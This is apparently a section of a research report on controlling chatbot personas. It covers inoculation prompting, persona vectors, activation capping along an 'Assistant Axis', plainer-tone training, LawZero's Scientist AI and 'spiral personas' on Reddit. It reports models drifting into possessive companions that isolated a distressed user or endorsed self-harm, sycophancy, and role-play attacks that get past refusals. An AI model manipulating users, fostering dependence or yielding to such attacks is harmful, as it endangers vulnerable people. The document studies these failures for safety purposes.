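Sometimes a developer has to train on examples that contain an unwanted trait. For instance, a company may want its model to learn from its best sales conversations even though the salespeople were pushy. Inoculation prompting deals with this by asking for the trait in each training prompt. The developer then leaves that instruction out when people use the model.

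Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to bully. In the earlier example of the two programmers, each security hole multiplied the odds of malice by eight, because a decent programmer rarely leaves one. If the prompt asks for a hole, and the decent programmer complies 90 per cent of the time and the malicious one 95 per cent, each example multiplies the odds by only 1.06. After three examples, the chance of malice is about 1.2 per cent instead of 84 per cent.

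*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) reports a small test of teaching a model to be playful, but not brief, using replies that were both. Ordinary training taught it both traits. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as under ordinary training but hardly any briefer. The method sometimes overshot with other combinations of traits. But an instruction's effect on the original model predicted its effect in training, so a developer can compare instructions before training.

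In the sales example, the company could add "Be as pushy as you can" to each training prompt and hope that the model learns the product knowledge without the pushiness. This approach might also have helped keep the model that Chang and colleagues trained on harmless persuasion from arguing for conspiracy theories.

Inoculation keeps the trait out of the default character, but prompts can still bring it out. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on insecure code with a system prompt that called it malicious and evil. The model behaved well without a system prompt, or with one asking for a helpful and harmless assistant. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought back the bad behaviour. "You write insecure code" brought back some of it, as did even a prompt telling the model to write secure code. A user of the inoculated sales model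 could presumably get the pushy salesman by asking for one, and might occasionally get him just by mentioning sales.

### The characters that remain

Retraining mainly changes how often a bad persona appears. OpenAI estimates that about a fifth of the undesired replies about emotional reliance remain after retraining. If the underlying persona also became five times rarer, Wolf and colleagues' theorem, with β at 5, implies that someone trying to bring it back would need a prompt only about a third of a sentence longer.

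None of the retraining methods here has been shown to remove a model's ability to play other characters. When Maiya and colleagues told their models to stop playing a role, the models kept their trained personas. The researchers didn't ask the loving model to write dialogue for a con man, and nothing in the method would prevent it.

Many users, such as novelists, would object if retraining did remove this ability. OpenAI responded to the sycophancy episode partly by promising a choice of default personalities, because it didn't think one character could suit 500 million weekly users.

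Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it. Maiya and colleagues used the same three stages to make a loving assistant and a saboteur, changing only the constitution and its accompanying prompts. They restrict access to their riskier models, but the training code is public.

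## Changing the model's internal state while it runs

Unlike retraining, which permanently changes a model's parameters, activation steering changes only the activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Kirk and colleagues used steering to make the warm and cold chatbots for their month-long trial, which shows that it can change a persona. A provider could also use it to keep a persona from changing, but would first have to work out which numbers to hold in place.

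### A direction in two dimensions

A language model produces thousands of numbers for each token at each of its layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Suppose it produced only two. When the model flatters someone, they average (5, 4), and when it doesn't, they average (1, 1). The difference is (4, 3), which has a length of 5. Dividing the difference by its length gives (0.8, 0.6), the direction towards flattery.

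To measure how far a state lies along this direction, multiply the matching numbers and add the results. The answer is the state's projection, which is 6.4 for the flattering average and 1.4 for the ordinary one. For a new state of (4, 2), it is

(4 × 0.8) + (2 × 0.6) = 4.4,

which is slightly closer to flattery. Subtracting three times the direction turns (4, 2) into (1.6, 0.2), and the projection falls to 1.4, the same as for an ordinary reply. The new state still isn't (1, 1), because steering only moves it along one direction.

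### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) calculated such differences for real traits and called them persona vectors. *Toward Steering LLM Personality* describes their method. For a trait such as "evil", Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote pairs of opposing system prompts ("You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI") and 40 neutral questions, for example about how to treat animals. The model under study answered each question ten times under each prompt. The researchers then averaged the activations for answers that showed the trait and subtracted the average for answers that didn't. The subtraction cancels what the two sets share, such as their language and subject.

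"Persona Vectors" computed vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up) in two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The projection of the model's internal state onto a trait's vector, measured at the last token of the prompt, predicted how strongly the reply would show that trait. A provider could therefore get a warning before the model starts writing, which is earlier than a filter that reads replies could give one.

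Adding a vector while the model wrote its answer strengthened the trait. Subtracting the vector weakened the trait but also lowered MMLU scores. The size of the drop depends on the method. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one form of steering kept MMLU within about 3 points of the original score, while another made the model worse on all three benchmarks and ruined its performance at high strengths.

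The directions for different traits also overlap in practice. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to be more nervous raised its nervousness score by 83.8 points, but also raised its carelessness score by 15.4. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering interfered with refusals, changing how often attacks succeeded and making models refuse harmless requests more often. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that a vector that works on average can have no effect on a particular prompt, or even the opposite effect.

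*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method finds no usable vector for some traits in open-weight models, but that a vector taken from a related fine-tuned model could supply the missing direction. Failing to find a manipulative trait with the standard method is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot express it.

### Steering during training

Chen and colleagues avoided the loss on MMLU by *adding* the unwanted trait while fine-tuning the model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on sales conversations full of flattery. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters until the activations have moved, say, 5 units towards flattery. If the developer adds a vector that supplies those 5 units throughout training, the model can match the examples without adjusting its parameters in that direction. When the developer stops adding the vector after training,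 the flattery should disappear.

Researchers call this preventative steering. It applies the same idea as inoculation prompting but uses a vector instead of an instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* notes that changing a prompt is simpler. Chen and colleagues reported that preventative steering reduced the traits without lowering MMLU scores.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) later reported less favourable results. Fine-tuning three models on data that showed sycophancy or hallucination raised their scores for these traits from 4–34 per cent to 89–100 per cent. With the strongest preventative steering, the scores still ranged from 28 to 76 per cent for sycophancy and from 70 to 95 per cent for hallucination. MMLU scores barely changed, but there was a change in the models' compliance with harmful requests.

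| Model | Hallucination score with the strongest steering | Successful attacks without steering | Successful attacks with the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 91% | 6% |

Steering against hallucination thus affected refusals much more than hallucination. In this case the side effect was welcome, and it may have partly repaired damage from the fine-tuning. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. On Qwen2.5 14B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42 to 59 per cent on one test, while the score for harmful answers fell from 67 to 61 per cent on another. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

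Tang and colleagues also subtracted the vectors at run time, which pushed both traits below 6 per cent on every model. The text stayed coherent except in one case, where the coherence score fell to 40 per cent. They steered the original models, which hadn't learned the traits from bad data, so although the results look better than those from preventative steering, the two can't be compared fairly.

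Persona vectors can also help a developer reject bad data before training. Chen and colleagues compared the activations for a dataset's answers with those for the model's own answers to the same questions. Fine-tuning on the dataset strengthened a trait more when the difference pointed further along that trait's persona vector. A company could run this check on its sales conversations if it knew which traits to look for.

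### Mapping the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model had moved from its default persona, a method that doesn't require naming the bad trait in advance.

The researchers began with a list of 275 roles, including editors, consultants, jesters and ghosts. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", to get 1,200 answers. Another AI judged how fully the model had taken on the role in each answer, and they averaged the model's activations for the answers that showed the role. They did this with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

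They then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation. The most important one was much the same in all three models, with roles such as consultant, reviewer and analyst at one end and bard, ghost and hermit at the other. The default Assistant was very close to the consultant end of this direction and somewhere in the middle of the other main ones.

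The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the default Assistant minus the average for all fully played roles. It is roughly a persona vector for "being the Assistant" and points in nearly the same direction as that main line of variation.

Steering along the axis changed who the model claimed to be. When the researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the Alibaba lab that developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose when steered strongly enough in the same direction. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests that also gave them a role to play.

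Two tests suggest that the axis already exists in base models. In the first, Lu and colleagues had Gemma's base model process answers written by the finished model. The main direction was almost the same in both models, with a similarity of 0.93 (1 would mean identical), though this could partly be because they shared the same text. The second test, which gives stronger evidence, steered base models along the axis as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant end, the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose.

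Post-training then seems to have added other associations to this direction, such as being an AI. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also suggests that post-training builds on existing directions, since vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the finished model.

### Which conversations cause drift

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects and tracked the chatbot's projection on the axis. The projection stayed in the Assistant's normal range when users wanted help with coding or writing. It fell much further when they talked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed the chatbot about its own nature. All three chatbots tested showed this pattern.

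The latest message had the most influence on where the model's next reply fell on the axis. Its content alone explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in that position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A sudden confession can therefore pull a model away from the Assistant, and a practical question can pull it back. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and gave unethical advice. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, its position on the axis returned to normal, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

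A persona's distance from the Assistant only partly predicts whether it will comply with harmful requests. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in one message and made a harmful request in the next. The model complied more often when its first reply was further from the Assistant, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). For example, the demon complied much more often than the angel, though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

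Still, some of the characters that Qwen and Llama drifted into were the kind of possessive companion that worries people, though nobody had asked either model to play one. One simulated user was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen promised, "I will be with you forever", and didn't encourage the user to talk to anyone else. In another conversation, Llama claimed a special relationship with a distressed user and eventually endorsed a wish to leave the world behind.

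### A floor for the Assistant

A provider could respond by steering every reply towards the Assistant, but that would also change replies that were already fine and could make the model less capable. Lu and colleagues therefore used a conditional rule, which they call activation capping:

- If the projection on the Assistant Axis is below a threshold τ, raise it to τ.
- Otherwise, leave the activations alone.

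Despite its name, the cap works as a floor. To return to two dimensions, suppose the Assistant Axis is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 4. A state of (5, 5) has a projection of 7, so nothing happens. A state of (5, 0) has a projection of 3, which is 1 too low. The rule adds the axis once, giving (5.6, 0.8), and the projection is now

(5.6 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.8) = 4.

The researchers set τ using 912,000 sampled responses, some from the default Assistant and some from models playing roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. It was also close to the average for ordinary Assistant replies. Many ordinary replies probably fall slightly below that average, so the rule likely changes some of them slightly too.

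Capping a single layer did little. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. The researchers report no capping results for Gemma.

They tested the method on 1,100 harmful requests paired with instructions to play a role. With the best settings, harmful responses fell by nearly 60 per cent. (Anthropic's summary for general readers gives the figure as roughly 50 per cent.) Performance stayed about the same on four benchmarks, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved it slightly.

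When the researchers replayed the conversations with the isolated users, the capped models still offered comfort but also suggested that the users seek out other people. The capped Llama identified the suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress.

These are good results for a method that requires no retraining, but many attacks still worked. Without capping, 65 to 89 per cent of the role-play attacks succeeded, depending on the model, so a 60 per cent reduction would still leave 26 to 35 per cent succeeding. The researchers also picked the best settings from many combinations using the same kinds of test that they report, which tends to make results look slightly better than they would on new data.

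The cap has one advantage over adding a fixed amount of steering, which a long enough context can outweigh in the formula from Bigelow and colleagues. The cap adds as much as is needed to keep the projection from ending up below the floor at the layers where it acts, whatever the conversation. But it can't guarantee that a harmful persona will never appear, because a character can change in many other directions. The angel and the demon, for example, are very different characters at the same distance from the Assistant.

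### Other languages and longer sessions

Lu and colleagues tested only open-weight models, none of which was among the most capable of its time or used written reasoning. AI systems played the users in most of the conversations, and the researchers acknowledge that real people may behave differently.

Later work confirms part of the findings. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis in Qwen 3 32B from a smaller set of roles and questions, and their English version almost matched the original (similarity 0.964). When they tried a role-play attack in nine languages, steering towards the Assistant cut the share of replies that clearly helped with harmful requests from 51 to 23 per cent.

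But the English threshold didn't suit the 30 other languages Yoo and colleagues examined. In each, the model's average state under ordinary questions fell below it. A cap set for English would therefore keep altering the model's state during normal replies, with the largest changes in languages with little text on the web. The axes differed too, with similarities to English ranging from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. They didn't measure how the English cap would affect the quality of replies in these languages, but a provider would probably need to calibrate it separately for each one.

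Models may also drift more during coding than the short conversations suggested. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions between people and AI agents, mostly on software. They copied each conversation at various points and used the copy to ask the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model that would normally deny having preferences might answer "Python". In one representative session, 17 of 23 models sounded noticeably less like their usual assistant than they did after meaningless text of the same length.

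Naming a favourite programming language is harmless, so this drift is much milder than telling a lonely user to give up on other people. It often began early and didn't grow steadily with the length of the session. Ding and colleagues could also reverse it without editing the activations, by inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and showed it how to answer. This restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they tried it on.

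Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the axis captures only one notion of the Assistant and probably misses some subtleties. *Many Are My Names* (2026) treats a similar direction more cautiously, using it as a scale for measuring change without assuming it is the one true direction of the Assistant.

Commercial providers already read activations, as Anthropic does with the probes in its filters. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues described changing activations in a product as an open challenge. The public can compare ordinary and capped versions of Llama 3.3 70B side by side in Lu's *Assistant Axis* (2026), a demonstration on the website Neuronpedia. A company that hosts its own model could cap activations in every conversation, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a cap.

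### What a capped model can still do

Capping could make a model worse at fiction. Requests to write in a particular voice were among the messages that moved models away from the Assistant, so a novelist's request for a convincing con man is likely to push the model into the kind of state that capping corrects. The capped Qwen still played the broker, but it refused unethical requests or steered them towards legal alternatives, which helps prevent real crimes but gets in the way of writing about them. None of the four benchmarks measures role-play, so the finding that capping preserves ability doesn't cover fiction. Readers could test this by comparing stories from the capped and uncapped versions without knowing which was which.

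Lu and colleagues did not measure persuasion either. Their case studies suggest that capping might make a model less likely to become someone's only confidant. A trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues could test whether users of a capped chatbot become less attached to it.

There is less reason to expect an effect on opinions. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots persuaded people best by giving them facts, and explaining things keeps a model close to the Assistant. Many of the characters at the helpful end of the axis are also consultants, tutors and coaches, whose work often involves persuading people. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards that end, the models described themselves more often as friendly, kind and helpful. A cap that works perfectly would therefore keep the model in a well-informed, likeable persona that users have good reason to listen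 to.

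## Building a text predictor that does not speak as someone

System prompts, retraining and activation capping can replace a bad character with a better one, but the system still speaks as a character. Some critics would instead build systems that don't talk like a person at all. The most modest proposal would change a chatbot's wording. More radical ones would change what the model learns to predict, or stop the system from composing text.

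### Whether chatbots should say "I"

In 1993, Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, criticised "the Humpty Dumpty syndrome", his name for language that attributes human qualities to technology (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025, *HumT DumT*). In *On AI Anthropomorphism* he argues that machines shouldn't use first-person pronouns, because he wants to keep people and machines distinct and make clear who is responsible for what a machine does.

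In a New York Times passage reproduced by FlowingData, he suggests replacing ChatGPT's refusal, "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you with that request," with a statement that OpenAI designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. Users would then know which company to complain to. Munger (2023), in *Ban LLMs Using First-Person Pronouns*, proposed making the rule against "I" compulsory. The usual defence of "I" is that it makes conversation easier. *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, published in The Common Reader, reports that ChatGPT gave this defence when asked about the issue, but still describes the pronoun as misleading.

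A short program could enforce a ban on first-person pronouns by checking for words like "I" and "my", but it would miss guilt trips such as "Your sister always gets the whole evening, and it's so quiet here once you leave". A strict ban would also rule out first-person narrators in fiction. If the provider made an exception for dialogue, a user could get the persona back by asking for dialogue.

In *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that whether AI can really be conscious is a distraction, because the illusion alone could lead people to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. In a passage Willison quotes, he calls for AI that "only ever presents itself as an AI" and never claims to feel jealousy or shame, to suffer, or to want a life of its own. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives his worry some support, since a month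 with a chatbot that claimed feelings made users more inclined to believe in AI consciousness.

Suleyman's chatbot would still have a character, however. TechRadar's *AI that seems conscious is coming* quotes him as wanting a "helpful companion" without the illusion. Such a companion could be honest about being an AI and still be warm enough for someone to depend on. If it never presented itself as anything but an AI, it also couldn't play a human opponent for a trainee negotiator.

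### Default or design choice

According to PC Gamer, Suleyman thinks that seemingly conscious AI will arise "only because some may engineer it". Marks and colleagues at Anthropic take nearly the opposite view of human-like behaviour in general. In their summary of the persona selection model, they call it the default and write, "We wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like". But they acknowledge that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to be warm and empathetic.

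Both sides can be partly right, because "default" can refer to the result of pretraining or to the result of developers' usual training process as a whole. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 saved versions of models from five families, ranging from base models to finished releases. Every base model deferred to claims in the prompt, but dropping a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent from base models and present in every post-trained one. The eagerness to please in conversation therefore seems to come mainly from post-training. It may arise without anyone intending it, but a developer might avoid it by changing the training.

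Cheng and colleagues also blame post-training for chatbots' human-like tone, since they found chatbots' answers sounded more human than ordinary web text. This is weaker evidence, because most web pages aren't conversations, and a base model that continued a chat would presumably sound like someone chatting. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version on the same prompts would be a fairer test.

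### Training a plainer tone

To measure tone, Cheng and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate whether a text is more likely to follow "He said" or "She said" than "It said":

score = log (probability after "He said" or "She said" ÷ probability after "It said")

"Hello!" gets a positive score for human-like tone, and computer code gets a negative one. The scores agreed reasonably well with human judgements. Texts with a more human-like tone tended to sound socially closer to the reader (correlation 0.87) and somewhat warmer (0.45).

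The researchers then compared the answers people had preferred with those they had rejected for the same prompts. Across five collections, the preferred answers sounded less human-like on average. The gap was small, with preferred answers about 4 per cent less human-like by this measure in the collection where it was largest. People may have preferred these answers for another reason, such as the amount of information they contained.

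Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to sound less human, using 500 pairs of answers in which people had preferred the less human-like one. They trained a second copy on 500 random pairs. The first copy's tone was significantly less human-like than that of both the second copy and the original model.

The effect on usefulness is harder to judge. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model favours the better of two answers, the plainer model beat the original on difficult chat, reasoning and safety, but did worse on ordinary chat. The copy trained on random pairs did about as well overall, so the plainer tone probably didn't cause the improvement. Tone can also affect the score directly. In one set of maths problems, 94 per cent of the wrong answers contained "I" and almost none of the right ones did, so a model could score well by favouring answers without the word, even if it were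 no better at maths.

On 500 prompts where the two models' tone clearly differed, readers preferred the plainer model's answer 40 per cent of the time and the original's 36 per cent, which isn't a significant difference. Some found the original friendlier and more engaging. Others found the plain answers clearer, or disliked an AI that apologised when it couldn't feel sorry. Readers judged only single answers, so someone who talks to a chatbot about a divorce every evening might choose differently. The researchers cite evidence that people want more empathetic language when they seek emotional support.

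Readers found that the plain answers gave more information in fewer words, which could even make them more persuasive, but the experiment didn't measure persuasion or attachment.

### What people remove to make text less human

*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) asked what "less human-like" means to ordinary people. In the study, 350 Americans read a total of 700 chatbot replies, highlighted whatever seemed human-like, and rewrote the replies to make them less so. For about 80 per cent of the replies, at least one participant found something human-like.

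Cheng and colleagues used these edits and earlier research to compile 28 kinds of change, some of which conflict. Participants removed "maybe" because doubt seemed human, but added doubt elsewhere so that the system wouldn't seem to hold opinions. They corrected typing errors because people make them. Some thought "Confidence: 100%" suggested a mind that could consider whether it was right.

A disclosure can also make things worse. One chatbot's reply described it as having been a teenager between 2008 and 2012. A participant changed "a teenager" to "a young AI", which still implies that it had a childhood. Some participants thought that replying to the user at all seemed human-like, but they didn't change this because a system that doesn't reply is useless.

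The study lists possible changes but doesn't measure how well they work. It suggests that a provider can't remove every trace of a person from a chatbot's text while keeping it a chatbot. Changes in tone can at most stop a model from adopting a persona by default. Training on the 500 pairs wouldn't obviously stop a model from writing a jealous lover's lines on request, though nobody tested this. Participants were less likely to object to human-like text when the user had clearly asked for role-play, so many of them might not have wanted a stricter rule.

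### Treating text as evidence

Anthropic's claim is about assistants, so it leaves open whether other kinds of system could be built. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build one. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports his warning that AI agents could "establish an individual connection" with people and persuade them to act against the common good.

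*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain what people write instead of imitating it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics of its central part, the Predictor. A user gives the Predictor a statement, and it returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with a probability of 0.05.

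Suppose a financial adviser's website includes the sentence "This fund is completely safe." An ordinary language model trained on the sentence as it stands becomes more likely to continue "This fund is" with "completely safe", especially after text that sounds like the adviser. If a user later types similar text, the model continues in the adviser's voice.

LawZero would first rewrite the sentence as "The adviser wrote on her website that this fund is completely safe", which is true whether or not the fund is safe. It calls this step contextualisation. The original claim becomes a latent variable, a statement whose truth can't be read directly from the data. The Predictor estimates how likely the claim is to be true, and does the same for other statements that might explain why the adviser wrote it, such as "The adviser earns a commission on every sale".

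Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the Predictor initially gives a 60 per cent chance that the fund is safe. An adviser with no commission would call it safe 90 per cent of the time if it is and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't. The chance that it is safe, given what she wrote, is then

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 87 per cent.

If she earns a commission and would call the fund safe 95 per cent of the time whether or not it is, her claim is no evidence and the chance that the fund is safe stays at 60 per cent. In the table at the start of this report, the same fact about commission made a language model more likely to write "completely", because people who earn commissions talk like that.

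| | Language model | Scientist AI's Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| What it learns from | "This fund is completely safe" | "The adviser wrote that this fund is completely safe" |
| What it estimates | The next word | Whether a statement is true |
| Effect of learning about the commission | A more confident sales pitch | Less trust in the claim |
| What the user gets | More text in the adviser's voice | A number |

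A jealous lover's letters would likewise enter the training data as facts about what someone wrote. Training would also never reward the Predictor for what happens after people read its answers, a condition Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. In the earlier engagement-training example, the gossip persona spread because its users came back. Under consequence-invariance, those return visits couldn't influence training.

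### Getting dialogue out of a Predictor

A system that returns only a probability can't beg anyone to stay. But the Predictor wouldn't meet the strict meaning of "cannot", because it would need a good model of manipulative people to explain what they write. Bengio and colleagues accept this and want a system that can predict agents without acting as one.

A determined user could probably turn those predictions back into speech. The user would ask how likely it is that a jealous boyfriend's next word is "stay", ask the same about other words, keep a likely one and repeat. With 20 candidates for each word, a 15-word reply would take 300 questions, which a simple program could ask. The result would be a language model built from true-or-false questions. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't rule out using the Predictor inside an agent, and they exclude deliberate misuse.

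Keeping every persona from reaching users would then depend on a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much more likely harm would be than if it gave no answer, and it withholds the answer if the added risk is too high. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent, but the guardrail estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction". As with a content filter, the difficulty for a guardrail against persuasion is that someone has to define the harm, and telling a user that "stay" is a likely next word is not harmful by itself.

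The main theorem in the 2026 paper concerns a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a Predictor that misleads people in a coordinated way:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those that fit the training data equally well, and C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. With invented figures of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, but nobody has measured them for a real system. The argument also covers only harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones, which excludes a single flattering answer.

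The paper also gives no finished algorithm for contextualisation, only a description of what it must achieve. On everyday subjects, nearly all the data would be things people said, with few verified facts to check them against. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor will still learn to distinguish what is true from what is popular, but say that this needs testing.

The Predictor would be far less useful than an assistant. LawZero says it is not one, and by itself it couldn't write a cover letter or teach fractions. The 2025 proposal describes other uses, such as helping scientists and checking the actions of other AI systems. The Predictor could still influence people. If investors came to trust its probability estimates, they might move more pension money because of them than they would on the advice of any charming adviser.

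### What LawZero has built

By late 2026 LawZero had a mathematical argument, money and computing power, but no working product. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) described a staff of about 40 that hadn't yet decided what to sell. The immediate goal was to build a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models. An executive said that a completely new alternative to ChatGPT or Claude might come "at the end".

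Later that July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments' C$300 million will pay for more researchers and computing infrastructure. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail.

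As a guardrail, Scientist AI would act as a content filter for an ordinary chatbot. It might filter better than existing systems because, unlike the chatbot, it wouldn't be trained to please, but the chatbot would still have all its characters.

### Systems that only label, search or fill in forms

A provider can avoid most of these uncertainties by restricting what the system may return. In a passage that FlowingData reproduces, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, favours AI built for specific tasks over what she calls an "everything machine". Bengio and colleagues also list narrow AI as one way to limit risk. The table shows how three kinds of narrow system would handle an unsuitable request.

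| Output | Example | Reply to "Write me a jealous love letter" | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | "Fraud" or "not fraud" | One of the labels | The choice and wording of labels |
| Search results | Passages that people have already written | Perhaps a love letter by someone else | The order of the results |
| Templates | "Your balance is ___" | The nearest approved sentence | The wording of the templates |

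The strength of the prevention depends on the kind of model that produces the output. A small classifier trained only to detect fraud cannot produce a persona, because it never learned to write. A full language model restricted to choosing a label still has the ability to produce one, so the provider can claim only that it never does, and that claim doesn't hold for copies of the model without the restriction.

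Search is a weaker safeguard. A search system writes nothing itself, but the web contains plenty of manipulative characters, and a user can ask for one. However, a page can't adapt to the reader as a chatbot can, and the provider could limit searches to a vetted collection. Training the ranking on clicks could still favour the most gripping pages.

The safety of templates depends on their writers, who could produce one like "Don't go yet, ___, it's lonely here." An editor can read all 200 sentences in a bank's help system before customers see them, but nobody can read all of a chatbot's possible replies. The gaps need checking as well, because a gap that accepts any text can reintroduce a persona. Even with harmless sentences, a system that learned to choose whichever one kept people typing could become tiresome, though its range would be very limited.

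A bank loses little by using only prewritten replies, since most customers want their balance or a replacement card. A tutoring service loses much more. A template can cover a common mistake, such as adding 1/2 and 1/3 and getting 2/5, but the pupil may defend that answer with reasoning no editor anticipated. Responding to that reasoning takes a system that can write new sentences.

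## Withdrawing models and features, and personas that move elsewhere

Even if a chatbot has to write new sentences, its provider can withdraw the model or feature that produces a bad persona. The persona then disappears from the product, but people who were attached to it may try to recreate it elsewhere. Both happened with GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought back within days and retired in February 2026.

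### Spiral personas

In spring 2025 people began announcing on Reddit that their chatbot had woken up. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, searched for these posts by hand and looked through, by her estimate, hundreds, if not thousands, of possible accounts. She called the characters "spiral personas" because so many of them wrote about spirals. They also wrote about recursion, their own self-awareness and an "ache" at having no memory from one chat to the next, and often decorated their text with triangular alchemical symbols.

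A typical case began with a user reporting that ChatGPT had "awakened". The user then introduced the persona online, usually with a manifesto it had written, and posted less and less about anything else. Some users and their personas then started a project, such as a website, a campaign for AI rights or a collection of "seeds", which are prompts that bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. In March 2026 Lopez updated her account in CivAI's *Parasitic AI* and estimated that about 30 per cent of cases involved a project. Some users eventually just relayed messages between two personas.

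Lopez found almost nothing like this before January 2025, a trickle over the next few months, and a surge at the start of April. The flattering update that OpenAI withdrew came out in late April, too late to have started the surge. The timing of an earlier GPT-4o update, on 27 March, fits much better. Users also credited the feature that let ChatGPT remember past chats, but OpenAI released it on 10 April, after the surge had begun.

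One person collected these cases and decided what counted as one, using public posts by people who wanted an audience. Someone with a quiet, private attachment to a chatbot wouldn't appear. There was no control group either. Lopez lists heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, but she doesn't compare these users with similar Reddit users whose chatbots never "woke up". Her work is good evidence that such personas existed and had a lot in common. It can't show how common they were, or how often they did harm. (She thinks most were harmful, mainly because they reinforced false beliefs, but that psychosis was the exception.)

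The shared themes, such as an "ache", are also weaker evidence than they look, because the personas' reports aren't independent. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) points out that language models learn from largely the same text, and that users were spreading the vocabulary to each other.

It is also unclear what persuaded people. One reader of Lopez's essay suggested that users may simply have believed that a sentient being was in trouble and wanted to help it. Lopez replied that the personas also made people feel important. If the reader is right, users were persuaded mainly by the claim that the chatbot was sentient, and a chatbot that stopped making that claim would lose much of its influence even if it stayed just as warm. The reader's explanation fits the change in beliefs about AI consciousness that Kirk and colleagues found in their month-long trial.

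### Starting a persona and keeping it going

Lopez reports that most large models can keep a spiral persona going once a user has one, which people can cite as evidence that such personas can't be prevented. But Lopez also reports that GPT-4o was almost the only model that started one unasked, and people who think prevention is possible can cite that.

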